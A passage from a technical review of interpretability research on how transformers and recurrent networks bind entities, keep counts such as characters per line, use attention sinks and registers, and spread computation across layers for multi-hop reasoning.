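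If the model updated the whole arrangement at the swap, the activations at the end of that sentence should determine the answers for all three boxes. In Gemma-2-9B, exchanging those activations affected only the box in question. Exchanging the activations at the prompt's last token had a stronger effect, whichever box the question was about. Information about the sock also reached the answer from its first mention without passing through the new box. Oh and Demberg conclude that the model mostly leaves the original links in place and redirects the lookup when it answers.

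Oh and Demberg found that 38 of the model's 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. One group of these heads seemed to handle the pointer. To test this, they copied only the heads' attention pattern, which determines which tokens the heads draw information from, from a prompt whose answer was in first position. This raised the score for "rabbit", the object in first position in the original prompt, by 6.79. With a control prompt that had new objects but the answer in the same position as before, copying the pattern raised the new answer's score by only 0.26. The pattern therefore carried the answer's position and very little about its content.

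They also tested whether these heads compare binding IDs. Changing the ID in the queries changed which ID received the most attention in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random change. Making the same change in the keys of the original target reduced this to 12%, as expected if the heads match query IDs to key IDs. The evidence was weaker in other models. The effects were small in a larger Gemma model, and in two Llama models the changes to queries and keys didn't cancel out. Most of the tests used three boxes and one swap.

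*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) also describes models that reread a link when they need it. In a test with two objects of different colours, the activations at an object's token revealed its own colours only slightly better than the other object's. This advantage disappeared within about 16 filler sentences.

*Slot Machines* (2026) describes a different arrangement, with one "slot" in the activations for the entity the text is currently describing and another for the previous one. The models tested used the previous-entity slot only in limited ways. Newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5 can do a task that seems to require more than this, so they may have better mechanisms for linking information.

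### A network that learns to look up variables

It is easier to study how training produces lookups of this kind when a network is trained only to perform them. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on 450,000 short programs. Each program has 16 lines that set a variable to a number or to another variable, followed by a line that asks for one variable's value. For example, a program might contain b = 8, then q = b, then z = q, with distracting assignments among these lines, and ask for z. Finding the answer takes three hops, from z to q to b to 8. The programs required between one and four hops.

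The network learned in three phases. At first it learned only to answer with a number, and its accuracy was about 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the network learned to choose the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This worked fairly often because the researchers generated the programs in a way that tended to put the starting numbers of long chains near the top. Much later in training, accuracy rose again and eventually passed 99.9%, whatever the number of hops.

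To find out where the trained network carried the number, Wu and colleagues swapped activations between the original run and one in which a different number replaced the 8. In programs that the first-line rule could not solve, the number moved along the chain of assignments between about layers 6 and 9, from the line for b to the line for q and on towards z. The third attention head in layer 8 took part in both the second and third hops, so the network partly reused an operation. But in four-hop programs, the researchers could not trace the number past the second assignment.

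They describe the residual stream as addressable memory, with a variable's name as the address and its number as the content stored there. At the end of each line, 26 directions encode the name and another 10 encode the number. Exchanging only the directions for the number changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and exchanging those for the name did so in 87%.

At each line, the network looks up the variable by name and copies its value forward, before it reaches the question. This is not quite the same as following pointers back from z to q to b, which would leave the 8 on its original line until the last lookup.

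The network also kept the first-line rule through the end of training. When the answer was on the first line, an early layer usually sent it straight to the final position. Wu and colleagues conclude that the general method developed on top of the rule and overrides it when necessary. A network can therefore have a working lookup procedure and still skip it when a shortcut gives the right answer.

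### How close are these to a programmer's pointers?

An ordering ID meets the main requirement for a pointer. Its value gives the location of the answer, and the same value retrieves a different drink when the story changes. It can also lead to another pointer, as the two lookbacks show. But it only partly fits Goodfellow and colleagues' description of a pointer. It depends on the order in which the story mentions the drinks, though not on which drinks they are, so it is also an input feature.

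These pointers differ from a program's in two ways, though. A program's address picks out one memory cell among billions, while a language model's positional pointer becomes vague for the middle groups when there are 20. A program can also write through a pointer, as Giannou and colleagues' hand-built machine does. But in the language models discussed here, a later token can't change what an earlier one has stored. The model has to put any new value at a later position or redirect the lookup, as it seems to do after a swap.

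These pointers are also short-lived. Llama forms one when the question arrives, follows it to another, and follows that to the answer. A program working through a long list would instead keep advancing and reusing the same pointer. The Neural Turing Machine did this when copying a sequence, but none of these experiments found a language model doing it.

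## Do networks keep counters and other bookkeeping values?

Trained networks keep counts, and their later computations depend on these counts. The best-tested examples all count something in a text, such as the characters on the current line. Networks also keep values that describe little or nothing about the input, and the harm from removing them ranges from none to severe. None of this research reports a value that records how many layers have run.

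### Counters in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a text one symbol at a time and updates its memory with the same weights after each one. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code, then coloured the text by the value of one memory cell at a time. One cell tracked line length, starting high on each new line and falling slowly with every character until the next newline. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or rose with the indentation of the code. One quotation cell kept track for about 230 characters, although the training signal reached back only 100. This evidence is visual, and Karpathy and colleagues did not test whether changing the line-length cell would make the network break the line elsewhere.

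The LSTM's design makes counting easy. A memory cell $c$ changes by the rule

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde c_t ,$$

where the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1, and the proposed change $\tilde c_t$ lies between −1 and 1. If both gates are 1, the cell can go up or down by 1. If $f_t$ is 1 and $i_t$ is 0, it keeps its value, and if both are 0 it resets. Large weights push the gates close to these limits, so training doesn't have to find exact values. The GRU, a similar network, instead takes a weighted average of the old value and the proposed one. Its memory therefore stays between −1 and 1, so larger counts have to crowd together.

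Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained small LSTM and GRU networks to recognise strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The training strings had up to 100 of each letter. On test strings with up to about 200 of each, the LSTM was right every time and the GRU 87.0% of the time. Plots of the LSTM's memory showed specific dimensions acting as counters. When the strings had a third letter to match, the LSTM used two counters.

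The LSTM's counter drifted, and beyond 256 of each letter the network began to reject correct strings and accept strings with one b too many. Weiss and colleagues explain that the gates had not quite reached their limits. For example, if each a adds 0.99 and each b subtracts 0.98, then 100 of each leave the cell at 1 instead of 0, and it takes one more b to bring the cell back to about 0.

A recurrent network makes one update per symbol, so the line-length cell could be counting either characters or updates since the newline. The letter counter is less ambiguous because it goes down during the b's while the number of updates keeps rising. In a transformer, the length of the text doesn't determine the number of steps, because the text enters all at once and the steps are layers.

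### How Claude counts the characters on a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a language model has to predict where each line ends. This is hard because the model isn't given each token's length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. In one example, the maximum width is 50 characters and the current line, which ends in "also called", has 42. Adding "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters, which fits, but adding "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line if that is the next word.

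The first two layers do most of the counting. Each token's initial activations contain information about its length. In the first layer, five heads each attend to the previous newline for a different number of tokens after it, then spread their attention over recent tokens. If a head is still attending to the newline, the line must be short so far. The head uses this to make a rough estimate, assuming about four characters per token, and adjusts it up or down if the tokens are longer or shorter than average. The heads' outputs add up to the count. The five heads' estimate accounts for 93% of the variation in the true count, and adding six more heads from the two layers raises this to 97%. The model therefore counts in parallel, like the hand-built counting head, instead of adding one character at a time like the LSTM.

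Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay close to a curve that twists through about six dimensions. If the model used a single direction, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the largest counts had enormous values, while giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions.

A curve also makes it possible to compare two counts with one attention head. A circle is enough to show the principle. Let $i$ be the current count and $w$ the line width, and give them the query and key

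$$q_i = (\cos \omega i,\ \sin \omega i), \qquad k_w = (\cos \omega(w-5),\ \sin \omega(w-5)).$$

The score is then

$$q_i \cdot k_w = \cos \omega(w - i - 5),$$

which is highest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width (if $\omega$ is small enough that the counts don't go all the way round the circle). With single numbers, the score would be a multiple of $iw$, which just keeps growing as the line gets longer.

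Claude's "boundary heads" do something similar on the more complicated curve. Each newline token holds the width of the line it ended. A boundary head rotates the curve for the current count against the curve for the width, so that it attends strongly to the newline when a certain number of characters remain. A single head's output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17, so it takes several heads with different offsets to give a usable estimate of the characters remaining.

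Near the end of the network, the model represents the characters remaining and the length of the expected next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a linear boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. This procedure is serial, because the model needs the count to work out the space remaining, and the space remaining to decide whether to break the line.

### Changing and misleading the count

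Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the count. Deleting the count's subspace from an early layer made predictions much worse when the next token was a newline, but had little effect otherwise. They also replaced the average activations for 42 characters with those for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. Replacing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to do this. Similar interventions on the number of characters remaining also worked.

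The researchers could also mislead the model with particular inputs. In files that record changes to code, the symbol "@@" marks a place from which the model may need to start counting. When the researchers put "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length, the model no longer reliably predicted the newline. Heads that normally attended from one newline to the previous one now also attended to "@@". Most of the 180 two-character strings they tested did only moderate harm. The most harmful were mostly code symbols or separators, and strings that drew more attention from these heads tended to do more harm. The model acted as if the line's length had changed when it had not, which fits Geiger and colleagues' condition that a representation must be able to be wrong.

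The character count is an input feature, because it describes the text. It also determines where the boundary heads attend, so it guides later processing as a bookkeeping value does. The researchers first tried probes and interventions, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They found the count when they searched for features with a learned dictionary of directions, which contained ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters.

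Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B, with most of it contained in three dimensions of layer 5. Deleting those dimensions sharply increased the line-breaking error at every width tested, whereas deleting three random dimensions had little or no effect.

They then trained the model in two ways on lines of up to 150 characters. One version learned from correct line breaks. The other was trained only to bring its internal count closer to an ideal helix, with no training signal from its predictions. On lines of up to 300 characters, the average error was 13.5 characters before training, 4.6 after training on line breaks and 7.3 after training on the helix. With at least five earlier lines as examples, the two trained versions differed by only about 0.4 characters.

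A better count explains only part of the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell from 13.5 to 12.9. Copying other low-dimensional subspaces or later layers recovered much more of the improvement. The deletion test shows that Llama needs the count, but training on the count's shape must also have changed other activations that affect the error.

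### Counting down to the end of a sentence

A language model runs once for each token it writes, so a count of the tokens left to write is close to a count of its own remaining steps. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found such a countdown in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which they describe in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They asked the model for sentences of a fixed length with a fixed last word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope".

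Llama stores the requested length at the prompt token "-word". Replacing the activations there with those from a request for a shorter sentence made the model favour the last word earlier, at the shorter length. The replacement worked from about layer 4 to layer 18. At layer 18, three attention heads read the length, and their combined output grows as the sentence approaches it. Llama can also infer a length that isn't stated. For example, after two random strings of equal length, it predicts that a third will end at the same point. Replacing the activations at the ends of the first two strings with those from shorter strings generally made the model predict an earlier end for the third. The heads match the current position with the target length on aligned curves, much as Claude's boundary heads do.

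Dunefsky and colleagues also ran Llama over a large collection of existing text. The same signal appeared near the ends of DNA sequences, cells in plain-text tables and tweets quoted in news articles. The heads therefore track the distance to an expected end in the text, whether Llama is writing it or only reading it.

### Sinks and very large activations

Some values carry almost no information about the text. Softmax forces each head to attend to something even when no position matches its query. Much of this spare attention goes to a few tokens, often the first in the text, which researchers call *attention sinks*. A sink is useful in Claude's counting heads because they attend to the last newline only while it is near.

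The same tokens often have a few activations that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced their origin in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second of 32 layers adds them, the residual stream carries them forward, and the MLP in layer 31 cancels them with values of the opposite sign. Before each attention layer and MLP, the model divides a token's activations by their overall size, so tokens with the same very large value become nearly identical. For example, (1000, 3, −2) and (1000, −5, 4) become roughly (1, 0.003, −0.002) and (1, −0.005, 0.004). Many heads can use this nearly constant result as a fixed place to put their attention.

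These values therefore behave more like an extra set of weights than like a counter. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that changes to a model's design or training can suppress either the sinks or the large activations without making the model worse at predicting text. But removing sinks from a finished model that writes one token at a time can severely damage it, according to earlier work described in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Masked diffusion models, which fill in a whole text over many passes, lose little when their sinks are removed.

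In tests on Qwen3 models, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports better results after fine-tuning with its own approach than with methods that suppress sinks directly inside attention. Suppressing sinks directly may disrupt what a model has already learned. So a trained model can depend on its sinks even though a model trained differently could do the same task without them.

### Register tokens in image models

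Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. In some of these models, a small share of patches, mostly in plain background areas, develops unusually large activations. Darcet and others proposed that the network was reusing these patches for its own computation, and added blank tokens, called *registers*, for it to use instead. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) explains that registers let the network compute internally without altering the tokens that represent the picture.

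*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the large activations to a small set of neurons. Editing these neurons moved the large activations to blank tokens added after training, and performance stayed the same or improved slightly. The paper describes the neurons' role as independent of the image, and notes that searching for image features that correlate with the neurons would not reveal it. This role is close to what Goodfellow and colleagues call state information, which is unrelated to the content of the input. However, the neurons only create the large activations, and the registers themselves may still hold information about the image.

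In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) studied DINOv2-small, an image model with four registers. Replacing one register's activations with their average had almost no effect, but doing the same to a second register as well reduced the similarity between the resulting representation and the original by about half.

They also used a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites a token's activations as a combination of a few directions, called *latents*, from a large learned dictionary. Deleting the five most active latents from the registers reduced the similarity by 48%, but deleting the five least active reduced it by 47%. In the version of the model without registers, the same deletion in the patches with large activations reduced the similarity by only 0.3%. Varma and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on disrupting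 the registers as a group, not on which concepts the deleted latents represent. But the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the registers may have caused most of the damage in both cases. The experiments also covered only one layer of one small model. They show that the network needs most of its registers, but they don't establish what it stores there or suggest that it stores a count.

### Latents that are active much of the time

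In language models, most of a sparse autoencoder's latents are active on very few tokens, but some are active on more than 10% of tokens, or even half. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these *dense* latents were artefacts of the method, as researchers had suspected. They deleted the dense latents' directions from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. Very few dense latents reappeared, so the directions belong to the model. The paper also sorts some of the dense latents by function.

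One group of latents tracks position. Some correlate with distance from the start of the whole text, and others, mostly before layer 10, with distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph. Like Claude's character count, these are counts of the input, but the evidence for them is only correlational.

Another group of latents seems to mark which topic is active without having a fixed meaning. These latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. In one text, one latent in a pair was active for facts about a casino and the other for the search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Pushing the activations towards one latent often moved the model's continuation towards the topic that latent had marked in that text. Another language model, used as a judge, could usually match a continuation to examples from the same text. For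 the pairs that worked best, it rated 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A temporary label would behave this way, although Sun, Stolfo and colleagues can't rule out that each latent has a general meaning that is hard to recognise.

A few latents affect how confident the model is. They lie in directions that the output layer almost ignores, but they add to the total size of the activations, and the model divides the activations by that size. Suppose the useful part of the activations has length 3 and the ignored part has length 4. The total length is 5, so the useful part shrinks to 3/5. Without the ignored part it would be 1, and larger values at the output make the leading prediction stand out more. Consistent with this, deleting one pair of these latents made the model's predictions more certain, and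 the effect was much smaller when the researchers kept the divisor fixed. These latents are a good example of bookkeeping without counting because they control a property of the model's own output. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and the rest may include other kinds of bookkeeping.

### Counting text and counting layers

If a transformer counts something in the text, the count would depend on the input and, once computed, stay the same from layer to layer. A count of the network's own steps would instead change from layer to layer and be the same for every input.

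| Value | Layer 5, 20 characters so far | Layer 5, 42 characters so far | Layer 15, 20 characters so far | Layer 15, 42 characters so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character count | 20 | 42 | 20 | 42 |
| Layer counter | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |

The counts in Claude and Llama belong in the first row. None of these studies reports a value that belongs in the second row, and none was designed to look for one.

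A probe alone can't show that a network keeps a layer counter, because it could probably identify the layer from almost any sample of activations. Very large activations exist only in the middle of the network, and the dense latents in Gemma occupy different subspaces in its early, middle and final layers. To show that a network uses a layer counter, an experimenter would have to change the counter's value and check whether later layers then act as if more or fewer steps had already taken place. An ordinary transformer may not have a layer counter at all, since its layers don't share weights.

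A masked diffusion model has more use for a step count, because it runs the same network over the text many times. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* describes work reporting that attention sinks in these models appear, move and vanish as the text takes shape. But a sink could move between passes without recording the pass number, and masking the main sinks makes these models only slightly worse.

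## Do large language models use their depth for successive steps?

Large language models use some of their layers for successive steps, but apparently far from all of them. In the most closely studied models, the layers in the second half mostly adjust the next-token prediction without building on one another, and harder problems don't seem to involve more layers. Yet similar models can answer a two-part question by finding the intermediate answer in one group of layers and using it in later ones.

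The *effective depth* of a model is the number of layers whose results later computation depends on. Researchers can only estimate it, and their estimates vary a lot with the measure they choose.

### Skipping layers in Llama

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether deeper models combine more intermediate results or spread the same computation over more layers. Across 132 publicly available models, deeper ones scored better on benchmarks, even after controlling for width. Most of their main results come from one model, the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, and only ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. They chose maths because earlier studies had found that damaging a model harms its maths performance unusually badly. For example, Gromov and others found that removing half of a model's layers had little effect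 on a general knowledge test but a larger one on maths.

They first compared the size of each layer's addition with the size of the residual stream it was added to. This ratio stayed fairly steady in the first half of the network, fell sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Some decline is normal, because the stream grows as layers add to it and the usual penalty on large weights discourages later layers from making proportionally larger additions. That would explain a gradual decline better than a sudden one. The direction of the additions changed at about the same place, with most layers before it partly erasing what was in the stream and most layers after it strengthening it.

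The next experiment was closer to a test of serial dependence. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer and measured how much this changed the addition $F_l$ that each later layer $l$ made:

$$\frac{\lVert F_l - \bar F_l \rVert}{\lVert F_l \rVert},$$

where $\bar F_l$ is the addition after the skip. A value of 0 means that the later layer did exactly what it would have done anyway. They recorded the largest value over all tokens and problems, so that a connection the model rarely used would still count. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed later additions a great deal, but skipping one in the second half changed them little. The late layers nevertheless affected the output about as much as the early ones. They therefore behaved rather like the hypothetical dog-scoring network, whose layers all contribute to the answer without using one another's results.

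In a variant of this experiment, the researchers skipped a layer only for the tokens up to some point in the text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network now had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. If the second-half layers had been computing intermediate results for later tokens, skipping them should have had a larger effect. The logit lens result is also consistent with this, since its predictions began to approach the model's final ones at around the same middle layer.

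In another measurement, Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's addition from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread further. This had strong effects between a scattering of layer pairs, which were not always close together. They compare these pairs to induction heads, in which a later head needs what an earlier one has copied. So the model did use some circuits with several dependent steps, even on ten maths problems.

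### Do harder problems use more layers?

A model that solves a problem step by step should need more layers for a problem with more steps. To test this, Csordás and colleagues gave each layer an importance $e_l$, based on how much skipping it affected later tokens, and calculated a *depth score*:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

The score is the average layer number, weighted by importance, so it rises if later layers matter more. The test used competition maths problems at several difficulty levels and factual questions with different numbers of hops, with 20 examples at each level. The score showed no sign of rising with difficulty or number of hops.

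However, the score is not very sensitive to the use of extra layers. Suppose that layers 1 to 40 of an 80-layer model are equally important and the rest don't matter, which gives a score of 20.5. If a harder question makes layer 45 equally important, the score rises only to 21.1. With pointer doubling, going from two hops to four takes one more step, and 20 examples might not be enough to detect so small a change. The maths levels are also only a proxy for the number of steps.

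A few prompts were examined in more detail by replacing one token's activations at a given layer with an uninformative average. This shows up to which layer the model still depends on information from that token. In a sum with several terms, the model depended on all the terms until about the middle of the network, after which none of them mattered much. A step-by-step calculation would have needed the later terms at later layers. The result for a two-hop question was less clear.

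Csordás and colleagues also compared a shallow model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers), with a deeper one, Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers). For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller model's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. This suggests that the larger model takes smaller steps through much the same computation. If it had instead done the smaller model's work and then gone further, its last layers would have been hard to predict. But the study tested only one pair of models, and a linear map could miss a rare calculation that contributes little to the activations' total size with almost no effect on its error.

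Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps, at least in the few examples they inspected. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic mostly failed to produce this effect. Large models' failure to use depth this way may therefore be partly due to their training on general text.

### Model size, reasoning training and proteins

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) applied similar methods to the Qwen 2.5 models in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* They estimated effective depth using three measures: the layer where additions switch from erasing to strengthening, the layer where the logit lens's divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the lens's top five tokens begin to overlap substantially with the final five. The table shows their estimates on GSM8K. In each cell,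 the first number is for the base model and the second is for a version that DeepSeek trained to write long chains of reasoning.

| Model size | Layers | Switch to strengthening | Divergence halved | Leading tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16, 16 | 22, 1 | 23, 23 |
| 7B | 28 | 11, 16 | 23, 24 | 24, 25 |
| 14B | 48 | 30, 30 | 40, 39 | 45, 44 |
| 32B | 64 | 46, 42 | 57, 55 | 59, 58 |

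Effective depth increases with model size but stays a roughly similar share of the layers. Reasoning training doesn't increase it consistently, which suggests reasoning models do better because they write more, not because they compute more deeply for each token. Task difficulty also made little difference. By the first measure, the 32B base model's effective depth was 43 on everyday sentence completion and 46 on both school maths and competition maths.

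These estimates may be unreliable. The three measures give effective depths of 46, 57 and 59 for the same 32B model, and the estimate of 1 for a 28-layer reasoning model is hardly believable. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. None of the three directly tests whether one layer uses another's result. A layer that follows a pointer to the answer and a layer that slightly improves a guess could both bring the logit lens's output closer to the final prediction.

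Some language models are exceptions as well. In Qwen 3 32B, Csordás and colleagues found that the early layers seemed to work independently of one another, and that a single later layer gathered most of their results and carried them to later tokens. The late layers still had little effect on later tokens.

The pattern also appears in protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) repeated the skipping experiment on 26 of these models from seven families. Skipping late layers usually had little effect on later computation, and in most families this became clearer as the models grew. The same was true of models that fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. In ESM3, however, the weakest effects were mainly in the earliest layers, and in ProGen3, which activates only part of its network for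 each token, the pattern didn't strengthen with size.

### Three regimes of depth use

If late layers don't build on one another, adding layers must improve a model for another reason. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities, or regimes.

In *compositional assembly*, each layer builds more abstract results from the previous layer's, as in the feature account. In *procedural assembly*, the layers are small steps along a smooth path, like the steps a computer takes to approximate a planet's continuous motion. In *ensemble averaging*, many layers make similar attempts at the same transformation, and their errors partly cancel. The three regimes predict different things about the activations and the loss.

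| Regime | Expected changes in the activations | If depth doubles, the part of the loss due to limited depth |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional assembly | Simple inputs stop changing early, and deeper models add new kinds of layer | Depends on the data |
| Procedural assembly | Small, even steps, with neighbouring steps in similar directions | Falls to an eighth |
| Ensemble averaging | Small, even steps, with neighbouring steps in nearly unrelated directions | Falls to a half |

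Procedural assembly differs from the program account, despite its name. A program that follows a pointer can replace "left" with "right" in one step, and that change is not smooth.

To compare these predictions with real models, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the angle between a token's activations before and after each layer. In Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turned the activations by nearly 90 degrees. For 99.6% of about two million tokens, each layer in between turned them by a similar angle, roughly 26 degrees. The other 0.4% hardly turned in the middle layers, as compositional assembly predicts for simple inputs. But the ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents, which often serve as attention sinks. Their activations are so large that an addition of normal size barely turns them, so these tokens are probably weak evidence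 about how the model treats easy and hard inputs.

In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer changed the direction of the hidden state less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. This counts against pure compositional assembly, in which the extra layers should do something new. What neighbouring layers added to the hidden state also pointed in largely unrelated directions, which counts against the hidden state following a smooth path.

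### How loss falls with depth

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues then looked at the loss itself, using 203 measurements from DeepMind's Chinchilla models. They assumed that it splits into separate parts for width $m$, depth $\ell$ and amount of training data $D$:

$$L = L_0 + A\,m^{-a} + B\,\ell^{-b} + C\,D^{-c} .$$

The first term, $L_0$, is the error that no model could avoid. The best fit gave a depth exponent $b$ of 1.2 ± 0.3. Leaving out the first and last layers, which seem to do different work, gave 1.1 ± 0.2. An exponent of 1 is called *inverse depth scaling*, which means that doubling the number of layers halves the depth-related loss.

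Averaging gives this exponent because the average of $\ell$ independent errors typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, and the loss grows with the square of the error. With 100 layers, the error is 1/10 of a single layer's and the loss is 1/100. With smooth steps, the loss falls faster, as $1/\ell^3$, because each step has an error of about $1/\ell^2$, and $\ell$ independent errors of this size add up to about $1/\ell^{1.5}$.

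The researchers checked this reasoning with small residual networks without attention. A teacher network with 128 layers produced the outputs, and student networks with 6 to 48 layers learned to reproduce them. When all the teacher's layers had the same weights, its activations followed a smooth path, and the exponent for well-trained students rose to about 3. When each teacher layer had its own random weights, the exponent stayed close to 1. The layers of these students also made small, even changes in nearly unrelated directions, as the middle layers of language models do.

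An exponent near 1 does not show which regime a language model is in, though. Students of the smooth teacher also had an exponent near 1 early in training, or when the teacher strongly favoured a few outputs and the students learned slowly. Incomplete training can therefore look like averaging. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain the result for language models, because they want to know how loss depends on depth once training has converged. They also acknowledge that some other mechanism might produce the same exponent and similar activations. The equation is also an assumption, although it fits the data to within 0.4% on average. Wider Chinchilla models tend to be deeper, which makes it harder to separate the effects of width and depth.

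Averaging and successive steps can coexist. One group of layers might do the first step and another the second, with averaging inside each group. Adding layers would then make the groups larger without adding steps. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues found signs of this in Pythia-12B by repeating an experiment that Meng and others designed. They gave the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", corrupted the name so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", and restored the original activations at one place at a time. Restoring them in either of two separate groups of layers could bring the answer back. The earlier group seemed to retrieve information about the Space Needle, and the later one to extract the city.

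### Questions with a hidden middle step

Two-hop questions test more directly for a second step that needs the result of the first. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer is Austin, but the question never mentions Texas. The researchers found that the model represented "Texas" on the way to the answer. This is only one example, but they manipulated the intermediate step as well as detecting it.

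In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Pythia models on many more questions. To complete the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from "Imagine" to John Lennon and from him to Yoko Ono. The researchers left out questions that a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer", since it might be guessing from a familiar association. To find out what an activation represented, they copied it into another prompt that led the model to describe it.

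When the models answered correctly, the middle answer (John Lennon) could be read at the word "Imagine" in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model, and the final answer (Yoko Ono) could be read at the last word in 71% to 86%. On average, the middle answer appeared in an earlier layer. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, it appeared at about layer 8 and the final answer at about layer 17. When the researchers stopped the last word from attending to "Imagine" over a stretch of seven layers, the model often no longer gave the right answer, so information had to pass from "Imagine" to the last word.

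The models failed many questions even though they knew both facts. Biran and colleagues suspected that the middle answer sometimes arrives too late, after the layers that store the second fact. To test this, they took the activations at one position from a later layer and put them back into an earlier one, so that the model could use the earlier layers again. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, some pair of layers produced the right answer. This is a lenient test, because a question counted as a success if any one pair worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs to try. Still, the result suggests that the models had the facts but lacked a second chance to look one up.

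*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, published by the research group EleutherAI, supports this explanation. It reports that transformers apparently have to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions, unless they write out the intermediate answer. Because the layers don't share weights, a fact stored in the layers that perform the first hop isn't available to the layers that perform the second.

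In longer chains, the order in which answers become readable matches the order of the hops less closely. According to *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), the final answer often becomes readable as early as the middle answers, or earlier. In four-hop questions to Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last token earlier than the first middle answer did at the subject's token. Biran and colleagues' data show a milder case in three of their six models, where the final answer became readable at the last word earlier, on average, than the middle answer did at that same word. A model might skip some hops by association, or it might use a middle answer before that answer takes a form the researchers can read. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by replacing a middle answer, but not from the order in which the answers appear.

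### One more layer for each hop

Models trained only on multi-hop questions work more regularly. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The model then had to answer questions with two, three or four hops, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", including combinations it had not seen in training.

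To find where each hop took place, the researchers exchanged the activations at the last token between pairs of four-hop questions. The questions in each pair differed in the person reached at one hop but agreed at the others. When they differed in the first person, the exchange had the most effect at layer 1 and hardly any in higher layers, presumably because the model had already used that person to find the next. When they differed in the second person, the effect was mainly at layers 2 and 3, and for the third and fourth it was deeper still. Each hop therefore depends on the result of the one before, as the program account describes, and uses a similar lookup.

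Yao and colleagues also trained shallower models on the amount of data that was enough for 12 layers. The table gives the percentage of questions the models answered correctly.

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

Yao and colleagues' models needed three layers to pass 90% on two hops, four layers on three hops and five layers on four. Sanford and colleagues' networks managed more hops than layers by doubling the number of hops combined at each layer, but their pointers were in the input text. Yao and colleagues' models store the facts in their weights, which may make it harder to combine hops in advance. Yao and colleagues call the depth experiment preliminary, and more training data might have helped the shallow models.

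They also prove that the number of layers must grow with the number of hops $k$ for some sets of facts, provided that attention doesn't depend on the person in the question:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH},$$

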